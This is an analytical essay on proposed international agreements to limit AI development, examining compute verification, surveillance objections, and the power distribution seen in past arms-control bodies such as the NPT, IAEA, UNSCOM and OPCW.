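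The inspection equipment would be cheap by the industry's standards. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more.

The plan assumes that each government hides as many chips as it can and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI possible. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Its main handicap would be a shortage of compute for both training and the experiments that lead to better methods. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's authors wrote that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. Inspectors would also monitor how people used the best legal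 AI systems, so the project could not easily use them for its research. The deal would also deliberately slow the discovery of better algorithms, which the project might otherwise copy.

The same author estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would, undetected, produce AI better than top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. On these estimates, keeping both governments in the deal matters more than finding the last few chips.

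The 98.5% depends on favourable assumptions. A passage from the plan's supplement, quoted by a reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% chance that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal. The 1.5% is therefore cautious within the group's model, but China could hide more if it started earlier or if American officials made mistakes. The group says it is still substantially uncertain about secret projects and that its members had different intuitions about them. It expects these projects to be much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding, because they could then start with much better AI.

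The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents as of January, so the missing 1.5% would be 225,000. At Alexander's price of $40,000 for an H100, they would cost about $9 billion, compared with an estimated $7 billion for the hardware in Colossus. Smugglers may have moved a comparable number of chips in 2024 alone.

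Nobody could find a gap of this size by estimating national totals from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on chip supplies and the other on the compute China's models require. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with large uncertainties. An error of 10% would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than the missing 1.5%. The plan therefore depends on complete sales records and inspectors who can go where they need to.

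A secret project might also be worth starting even if it would probably fail. The AI Futures Project argues that the low chance of success, which it puts below 10% in its scenario, would discourage China from trying. A reader of its blog objects that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. China would then gain from the deal whether or not its secret project succeeded, unless the United States discovered the cheating and had a good way to punish it.

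### The "global panopticon" objection

Several critics of the plan said its chip rules would create a "global panopticon", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Alexander replied in July 2026 in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the plan regulates a few large companies and leaves ordinary people's devices alone. Chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove they were running the code they claimed to run.

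Alexander compares this to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep their stock secure and submit to inspections, and most people never notice. He guesses that the plan would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile in regulatory burden. He adds that much of this already exists. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify certain customers and certify their physical security, and he found no objections at the time from the people who now warn of dystopia.

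Phones and laptops would not need a licence. The plan estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and no government could organise that in secret.

This is a good answer for an agreement that covers only large training runs on today's hardware, but the comparison with drugs is less comforting than Alexander intends. He mentions that the ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. Governments can enforce the rules for Xanax mainly at factories and pharmacies because a limited number of businesses make and sell it, while they enforce the cocaine ban in streets and homes because so many people can carry the drug. AI chips are closer to Xanax now, but that might change.

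Some verification methods would also involve watching people. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips, to confirm that they aren't working on secret projects. This would cover far fewer people than surveillance of a whole population, but it would take away some of the experts' privacy in a way that factory inspections wouldn't.

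A more serious objection is that enforcement could expose what people do with AI. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the plan would make nearly all use of AI physically accessible to government monitors in readable form. If businesses, politicians and private citizens came to rely on AI for most of their work and advice, monitors with that access could see almost everything they did. The plan includes zero data retention, a rule that AI companies must not store what users type, but the rule would fully protect the use of only a small number of comparatively weak models, and nothing would penalise a government that quietly dropped it.

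The critique cites limits of 100,000 H100-equivalents with full protection, 100 million with partial protection and 100 billion with none. If companies reached all three limits, about 99.9% of the computing would have no protection. The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, so users would gradually lose the ability to run an up-to-date model on their own machines.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a reply to the critique that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives. The plan would spread frontier AI among more companies and countries, and the public would see more of how companies trained it. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more computing under zero data retention. Another participant said the American government can already obtain recorded conversations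 when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing. But today it has to go through the company, which can object. Direct access to the hardware would let the government bypass the company.

Kokotajlo's concession matters because it separates checking the size of training runs from reading what people ask an AI. An agreement that limited only training could rely on chip counts and slow links, and inspectors would learn nothing about users. One that also had to stop people from using AI for forbidden research would need to examine what the systems were doing. The panopticon objection is already strong against this monitoring, unless governments can automate it so that officials receive only evidence of a violation.

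### What happens when dangerous AI needs less hardware

Alexander's reply depends on frontier AI needing rare and expensive machines. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the cost of running finished models, whereas most proposed limits apply to training, so it doesn't show that a limit on large data centres would become useless almost immediately.

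The cost of running a model can fall without making it any easier to train. A company might train a very large model and then use its answers to teach a smaller one. The small model is cheap to run, but the company still had to pay to train the large one. A company can also train a small model for longer than usual, which raises the training cost but makes the model cheaper to use. Lower profit margins and more efficient software for serving customers also reduce prices.

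Running costs still matter to inspectors because someone who had stolen a dangerous model would need only enough hardware to run it, and lower costs would let a small group run more copies. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising safeguard is to keep each model's parameters in a few closely guarded data centres. Inspectors could then watch those sites instead of every computer that might run a copy.

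To see how a limit on training might weaken, suppose that training a dangerous system now takes 100,000 H100s for three months, and that inspectors visit every site with at least 1,000. If better methods reduce the number needed by a factor of *r* each year, the number after *t* years is 100,000/*r*ᵗ. It reaches a threshold *T* when

*t* = log(100,000/*T*) / log *r*.

If *r* is 3, an assumption chosen for illustration, the requirement falls to 1,000 chips after 4.2 years. A developer could then train the system at a site just below the threshold. If governments lowered the threshold to 100 chips, they would gain about two more years. The table shows how long different thresholds would last.

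| Assumed yearly fall in chips needed | Falls to 1,000 chips | Falls to 100 chips | Falls to 10 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 17.0 years | 22.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

The last row assumes that training needs fall as fast as running costs. Epoch AI's figure is for running costs and doesn't establish this. All the times would be shorter if developers could combine several small sites.

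Hardware is also getting cheaper. Alexander says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year, which he uses to argue that a few percent of extra regulatory cost would hardly matter. But the same trend lets more people buy powerful machines. Ten H100s cost about $400,000 at his price. If prices kept falling by 30% a year, the same computing power would cost about $20,000 after 8.4 years, which a small business or a keen hobbyist could afford. A reader of Astral Codex Ten was already worried about having to register a powerful home server, or about manufacturers building in locks that control what its owner can do.

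Under the plan, if production of phones and computers were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments could cap it and let companies trade permits, or require redesigned chips that can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI makes the economy grow much faster. Redesigned chips would avoid the need for inspections in people's homes, but would give manufacturers and governments more control over what people can do with their own computers.

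Falling hardware needs would also weaken the estimate for secret projects. Suppose the leading companies had just enough compute for a dangerous system when the deal began, and a secret project had 30 times less. If the compute required fell threefold each year, the project would have enough after 3.1 years. To keep the project short of compute for ten years, the requirement would have to fall no faster than about 1.4-fold a year. The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed, but its estimate of more than a decade also depends on governments keeping algorithmic progress slow.

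The sudden discovery of a much more efficient AI method could invalidate the estimate. The reader of *Additional research for Plan A* who quoted the supplement noted that a typical secret project in the group's model would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents before inspectors found any of them. If a human brain does about as much processing as one petaflop per second, that would be enough for more than a million brains. On this view, the project would have enough hardware but lack a sufficiently efficient method. A co-author of the plan replied in a similar discussion that people have long tried to develop brain-like AI without success, and that breakthroughs that work with far less compute have been rare.

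Governments could try to prevent such discoveries by restricting research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on dangerous AI research as well as on the scale of training. Discussing the plan's launch, a commenter told the AI Futures Project that limits on giant data centres might not be enough, because researchers could publish a method that made modest hardware dangerous. The commenter wanted advanced AI knowledge restricted to researchers with security clearances, and cited American secrecy laws for radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that this can work.

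Kokotajlo was open to this if governments had the political will, but he warned that the public would find it harder to judge the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is generally bad. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, noted that if American and Chinese officials sat in on each other's research, both governments would learn of any very efficient method and could use it in secret. Secrecy would therefore protect against terrorists and rogue companies better than against the two signatories. It would also leave the most powerful knowledge with a few officials and cleared researchers, an outcome that people who fear a human power grab want to avoid.

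The amount of surveillance needed depends largely on which danger the agreement is meant to prevent. A decisive advantage is measured against what others have, so a small secret project would pose less of a threat if everyone else's licensed AI was improving. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous however good other people's models were, although better medical defences might reduce the harm. An agreement meant only to stop one group from overpowering the rest could therefore leave small computers unmonitored for longer than one meant to stop every misuse.

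The panopticon objection becomes strong once a few dozen ordinary machines are enough to train a system that the agreement must prevent. At that point, inspectors would have to enter universities and small businesses or control what people's computers could do, and governments might restrict what researchers could publish. With the illustrative threefold fall, this would happen in about seven or eight years. Alexander accepts that a deal no longer works once academic hardware is enough, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He says that stopping the trend entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian, and he would rather complete the deal's work within a few decades. Governments could commit to that by setting a permanent minimum size for the sites inspectors may enter and an expiry date for inspectors' powers in the treaty, although a cheating state would then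 know how long it had to wait.

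## What have past arms-control agreements done to the distribution of power?

Since 1945, governments have set up several international bodies to control dangerous weapons. The most powerful one they considered never came into being.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier and presidential adviser Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to give them up. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and own what those plants produced. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, and anyone else would need its licence for other atomic work.

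Baruch expected this monopoly to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else's would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owner intended. He also wanted the authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse.

An authority like this comes close to the enforcer that critics of an AI treaty fear, although Baruch didn't propose to give it an army. The authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, making it harder for one country to seize them all. But Baruch estimated that a government that seized a single plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so he wanted punishment to be fast and certain.

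That led to a dispute over the veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto punishment, but Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the agreement. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the earlier American report on which he based his plan had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

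The Soviet government had good reason to value its veto. Most UN members were closer to the United States, so majority voting could have let Washington direct the punishments. The order of events also favoured the Americans, who would dispose of their bombs only once the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and then discuss how to enforce the ban.

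Neither government changed its position. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

A compromise on the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway shows from Soviet archives that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but only within the Security Council system. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said four decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Harry Truman wouldn't give up American bombs either. It's hard to tell from this whether Stalin would have held back if he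 had trusted Truman, or wanted the bomb regardless.

The Americans weren't very flexible either. According to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had shaped the earlier report, called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical.

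### A treaty with two classes of member

Governments eventually settled for a treaty that left nuclear weapons with the countries that already had them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. India first tested a device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it could join the treaty only by giving up nuclear weapons.

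The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) imposes very different duties on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and on all other parties. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of their nuclear material, while the five don't have to accept inspections. Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. Any amendment needs the consent of all five, so the other parties can't vote to end the five's privileges.

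The members without nuclear weapons did get something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made their neighbours less likely to build bombs and recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology. They also had some leverage at first, because the treaty was due for renewal after 25 years and the five recognised nuclear powers needed their votes to renew it. An expiry date can restrain privileged states as well as inspectors, but the members gave this one up in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

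Progress on disarmament has since been poor. The treaty now has 191 parties, which meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the draft lost its criticism of countries expanding their arsenals and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the war in Iran and partly to the five's resistance to serious disarmament talks.

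Powerful states have also blocked agreement at Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conferences for other reasons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the United States did so in 2015 and that Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. The immediate dispute in 2026 was that the United States wanted the conference document to fault Iran, and Iran refused.

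SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and that Russia and the United States held about 83% of those available for use (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). The total is far below its Cold War peak, mainly because of agreements between those two countries and the end of their rivalry. SIPRI expects it to start rising again.

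The treaty looks better as a limit on the number of nuclear powers. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were probably seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

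Kennedy's 1963 forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons is a poor measure of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and warning of what might happen without one. Later that year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all but underground tests. The high cost of bombs and the American promise to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also discouraged countries from building their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, because it gave governments a way to reassure their neighbours, but nobody knows how many nuclear powers there would be without it.

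The treaty therefore had two opposite effects on power. It legally recognized five states' advantage over all others, and it limited how many leaders could order a nuclear attack. Some AI proposals would also give leading states special authority. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a governing council whose first members would be the United States and China.

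### Inspectors who can only report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch proposed. It mostly audits what governments declare, rather than owning the world's uranium or running its reactors. Summerscales explains that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more common than people had thought, so controlling every mine was no longer realistic. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while accepting regular IAEA inspections. The agency responded with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

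The agency also can't punish anyone. If its board finds that a country has broken its inspection agreement, the board reports this to the Security Council, where a binding decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member (ABP Live, *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, 2026). The board found Iran in breach in June 2025 over uranium traces at undeclared sites. It put off reporting the breach three times, then voted to do so on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any penalty in the Council.

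Israel and the United States used force without waiting for the Council. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the board's finding in 2025, and the United States soon joined, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The two countries attacked again in February 2026. The treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, and Israel is not a party to it.

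The attacks have left inspectors knowing less. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In November, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors hadn't seen the bombed sites since the attacks and that the agency couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

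Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors could not return to the country's damaged nuclear sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted access to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He offered no proof, and Iran has obvious motives for keeping inspectors out, but governments have used UN inspections for spying before, in Iraq.

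### Spying through UN inspections in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had wider rights than the IAEA. Its inspectors could demand immediate access to any site, and American pilots photographed the country for them from a U-2 spy plane. Because the UN had few people who knew how to find hidden weapons, governments lent the commission most of its experts, including some from intelligence services.

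In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. UNSCOM had installed cameras to monitor suspect sites, and the Americans hid listening devices in the system that transmitted the pictures. The intercepted messages could help the United States learn how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself, which was outside the commission's mandate.

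By then the inspections had ended. UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for almost four years. The spying made Iraq's objections more credible, even though Iraq had repeatedly lied to the inspectors. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors directly so that they would answer only to the UN.

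UNMOVIC's inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own search team later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. This more independent inspectorate was right about the stockpiles, but it couldn't stop the strongest state from going to war.

### One rule for every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all 193 member countries. They must declare their chemical weapons, destroy them under inspection and never make more. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the convention through a council of 41 countries, none of which has a veto. Any member country can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote.

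The equal rule has achieved much more disarmament than Article VI. Members have destroyed all of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023. The equal rule wasn't the only reason for the difference. Governments also found chemical weapons easier to give up than nuclear ones, because they are less useful against a well-equipped army and don't deter a nuclear attack.

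Strong states also got some special treatment in practice. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012 without penalty. In the law implementing the convention, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibited inspectors from taking samples out of the country. No member has demanded a surprise inspection. Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, including against civilians. In 2021 the other members imposed a mild punishment by suspending its voting rights.

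The OPCW also showed how a powerful member can put pressure on an international body in which no member has a veto. Its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, won re-election unanimously in 2000. Two years later the United States accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Its share of the budget was 22%, and it had fallen behind on its payments. At a special conference in April 2002, members voted 48 to seven to remove him, with 43 abstentions.

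Bustani said the real reason for his dismissal was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought in OPCW inspectors and weakened the American case for war. John Bolton, the US official who led the campaign against him, said Bustani was a poor manager. In 2003 the tribunal that hears employment disputes at many international organisations ruled that the dismissal was unlawful, because officials can't be independent if member states can dismiss them at will. It awarded him the rest of his salary and €50,000 in damages, but he didn't get his job back.

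The United States was able to remove the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) because it had enough votes and the budget depended heavily on its money. It did not need a veto or a change to the convention. A cap on each member's share of the budget, and a rule that only a court can dismiss the director, would have made this harder. The OPCW survived, and other members lost no rights. A government that captured it would have gained control of some inspectors and confidential declarations, which is far less than control of a country.

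### How long the agreements lasted

Arms-control agreements have often ended because a powerful state no longer wanted them. The table lists some that lapsed or collapsed.

| Agreement | What it limited | In effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | American and Soviet missile defences | 1972–2002, about 30 years | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | American and Soviet land-based missiles of certain ranges | 1988–2019, 31 years | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
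| Agreed Framework | North Korea's plutonium production | 1994–2002, 8 years | It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026, 15 years | It expired, three years after Russia suspended its participation |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's uranium enrichment | 2016–2018 in full | The United States withdrew, and Iran later exceeded the limits |

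The Iran deal was the shortest-lived. It capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, and inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to break the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% two years later. Better verification wouldn't have saved the deal, because the United States objected to its terms.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Since it expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more weapons and notes that nuclear-armed states have also become more secretive. Without the information the treaty provided, each country has to guess more about the other's arsenal.

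Other agreements have lasted well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years and the Chemical Weapons Convention for 29. Agreements between two or a few governments seem more fragile, since one withdrawal can end them, but there are too few cases to establish how likely collapse is. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 50% chance that its proposed deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040 looks reasonable given this record. Because AI could give its owner a decisive advantage, even a brief collapse might matter more than decades of prior compliance.

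### Why no inspectorate became a tyranny

None of these bodies came to rule its members. After almost 70 years, the IAEA still has no army, can't make laws, and can be refused entry by governments it wants to inspect. This is good evidence against the idea that international authorities inevitably grow into world governments. The more common problems have been weakness and pressure from strong states.

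But governments made these agencies weak on purpose, so their record is little evidence of what a strong one would do. Nobody tested the authority Baruch proposed, which would have had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear plants and the right to punish violators without a veto. The Security Council has the legal power to authorise force, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself or its friends. The veto prevents the Council from tyrannising the great powers, and also from enforcing rules against them.

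There have also been too few cases to rule out a substantial risk. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an agreement that halved a 20% chance of a power grab was worthwhile if the chance of capture was below about 11%. Suppose five inspectorates each independently had an 11% chance of turning into a tyranny. The probability that none of them would do so is 0.89⁵, or about 56%. A clean record would therefore be unsurprising even if the risk were as high as people should accept.

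Unlike the uranium and nerve gas these bodies governed, AI could itself do the work of enforcement, such as searching buildings, reading intercepted messages and running an agency. Inspectors have had to rely on governments for experts, money, intelligence and any use of force, which allowed the United States to misuse UNSCOM and remove Bustani. An authority that held the most advanced AI might be able to resist such pressure, but its members might also lose control of the authority.

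## Who would hold power under a treaty that limits AI development?

In past arms-control agreements, most power went to the states that held vetoes, provided the funding or could leave with little harm to themselves. Several research groups have proposed treaties to limit AI, and each treaty would determine who decides what is allowed, who inspects, who can punish, who may leave and who declares the danger over.

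### A halt run by two governments

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had solved the main safety problems.

Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many for its R1 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission, and nobody could keep hardware equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small company could therefore need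 permission for fairly modest work, but it would struggle to break the ban with the chips it could lawfully keep unmonitored.

An Executive Council would govern MIRI's proposed agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. MIRI wants nearly every country to join the agreement but few to sit on the council, so that the council can change the rules quickly. Each council member would have a veto. The council would appoint the technical agency's director-general and could dismiss them. Council members would also pay the agency's whole regular budget. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits for everyone at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

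Other countries would have to follow the treaty's rules but would have no vote. If a French laboratory wanted to train a medium-sized model, for example, it would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse or demand changes. The laboratory would also have to show the agency its training code and data. Only the American and Chinese governments would have the right to receive everything the agency learned. The treaty would thus openly give two governments the kind of privileged access that American intelligence got in Iraq by secretly misusing the UN inspectors' equipment.

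The council could also amend the treaty without asking treaty members outside the council. Those members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council could ignore them. The draft leaves open which states might join the council later, though it mentions those with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Each new council member would presumably want a veto too, so sharing power more widely would slow the council's decisions.

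The vetoes matter most when somebody suspects the United States or China of cheating. A surprise inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single member that power. The consensus rule would also let either country block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

However, a member could use force without the council's permission. If it had credible evidence that any state was trying to develop superintelligence, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips or bomb data centres. It would have to publish its reasons, try other measures first unless the case was urgent, and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or try to change the target's government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack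 afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could veto any criticism. Although every member would have the same right to attack, only a few would be able to use it.

Under this arrangement, the United States and China would restrain each other roughly as Deudney recommends. Neither could change the rules or remove the director-general alone, so anyone who wanted to capture the agency would need both governments. For everyone else, the arrangement looks more like a hierarchy with two rulers, because nothing in the voting rules would stop the two from favouring themselves. The agency could permit training runs above the ban's threshold for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine, and the two governments could together ensure that these exceptions went mainly to their own companies.

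MIRI accepts that authoritarian governments could abuse centralised computing and the tracking of researchers. It argues that the present course is much more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. Under the draft treaty, there would be no superintelligence for anyone to seize, and governments would have time to build institutions that could control one.

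This is a good answer if superintelligence is the main source of dangerous power, but it applies less to the AI that already exists. Companies could keep using models they had trained before the agreement, many of them far above the new limit, while a country without such a model probably couldn't train one. The ban would stop the leaders from getting further ahead but might also preserve their existing lead.

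### Safety institutes that can pause development

A treaty could instead allow development to continue until an oversight body judges it too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes strict oversight of all development above a set amount of training compute. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's defences against theft, and its corporate governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it considered the risks unacceptable.

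The audit of company governance could help guard against a power grab from inside a developer. For instance, an auditor could ask who can give a model secret instructions, or whether the chief executive can bypass the safety staff. Such an audit would fill a gap in the White House Accord.

Whoever sets the compute threshold would hold an important power, because the threshold determines who needs permission. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Somebody would also have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient. One proposal has the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to do this, while other researchers think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. A conference of governments could hardly revise the threshold that often, so the power would probably pass to technical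 staff.

The institutes would also have wide discretion, because testing AI is still an immature science. The UK's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Much would therefore depend on whether the treaty required proof of safety or proof of danger. The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety, and under that rule an unconvinced institute could stop almost any project. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger. He suggests tests that would settle the question for most people, such as a controlled trial of whether AI lets non-experts make a biological weapon. Under that standard, developers would win most disputes until someone ran such a trial.

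A network of institutes is harder for one government to capture than a single agency, but its voting rule could undo that advantage. If any institute could order a pause anywhere, a government could use its own institute to hold back foreign competitors. Requiring all of them to agree would let each one block a pause to protect its national champion. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. The Chinese government is unlikely to let a network without a Chinese member decide when Chinese companies must stop.

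### Plan A: two rivals that inspect each other

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* assumes that superintelligence will come. It aims to slow development so that the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Mutual inspections of data centres would let the American and Chinese governments enforce the limits they agreed on.

Astral Codex Ten explains that companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would still train and sell models below a ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the most brilliant humans while AI systems worked on safety and other problems. Everyone in the world would have access to the permitted models.

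A power grab is easier when one project is far ahead of the rest, or when a few insiders have AI that nobody else has. This design addresses both conditions. Companies would publish their research, so those that were behind could catch up. The AI Futures Project also recommends limiting the gap between the models a company's staff use and those it sells, starting well before any agreement with China.

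This openness has an exception. According to the LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the group of governments running the agreement, which the plan calls the Consortium, would want publicly released AI to be bad at AI research, because models that are good at it would help secret projects. But that same skill would let the people with access to the unrestricted models get ahead of everyone else.

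Countries other than the United States and China would become what Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander describes including them as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. Because these benefits would be a gesture, the United States and China could also withdraw them.

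The observers might have more leverage than this suggests. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have some control over the supply of chips or the machines that make them. He expects them to bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees. A country that hosted foreign data centres could also threaten to cut off their electricity.

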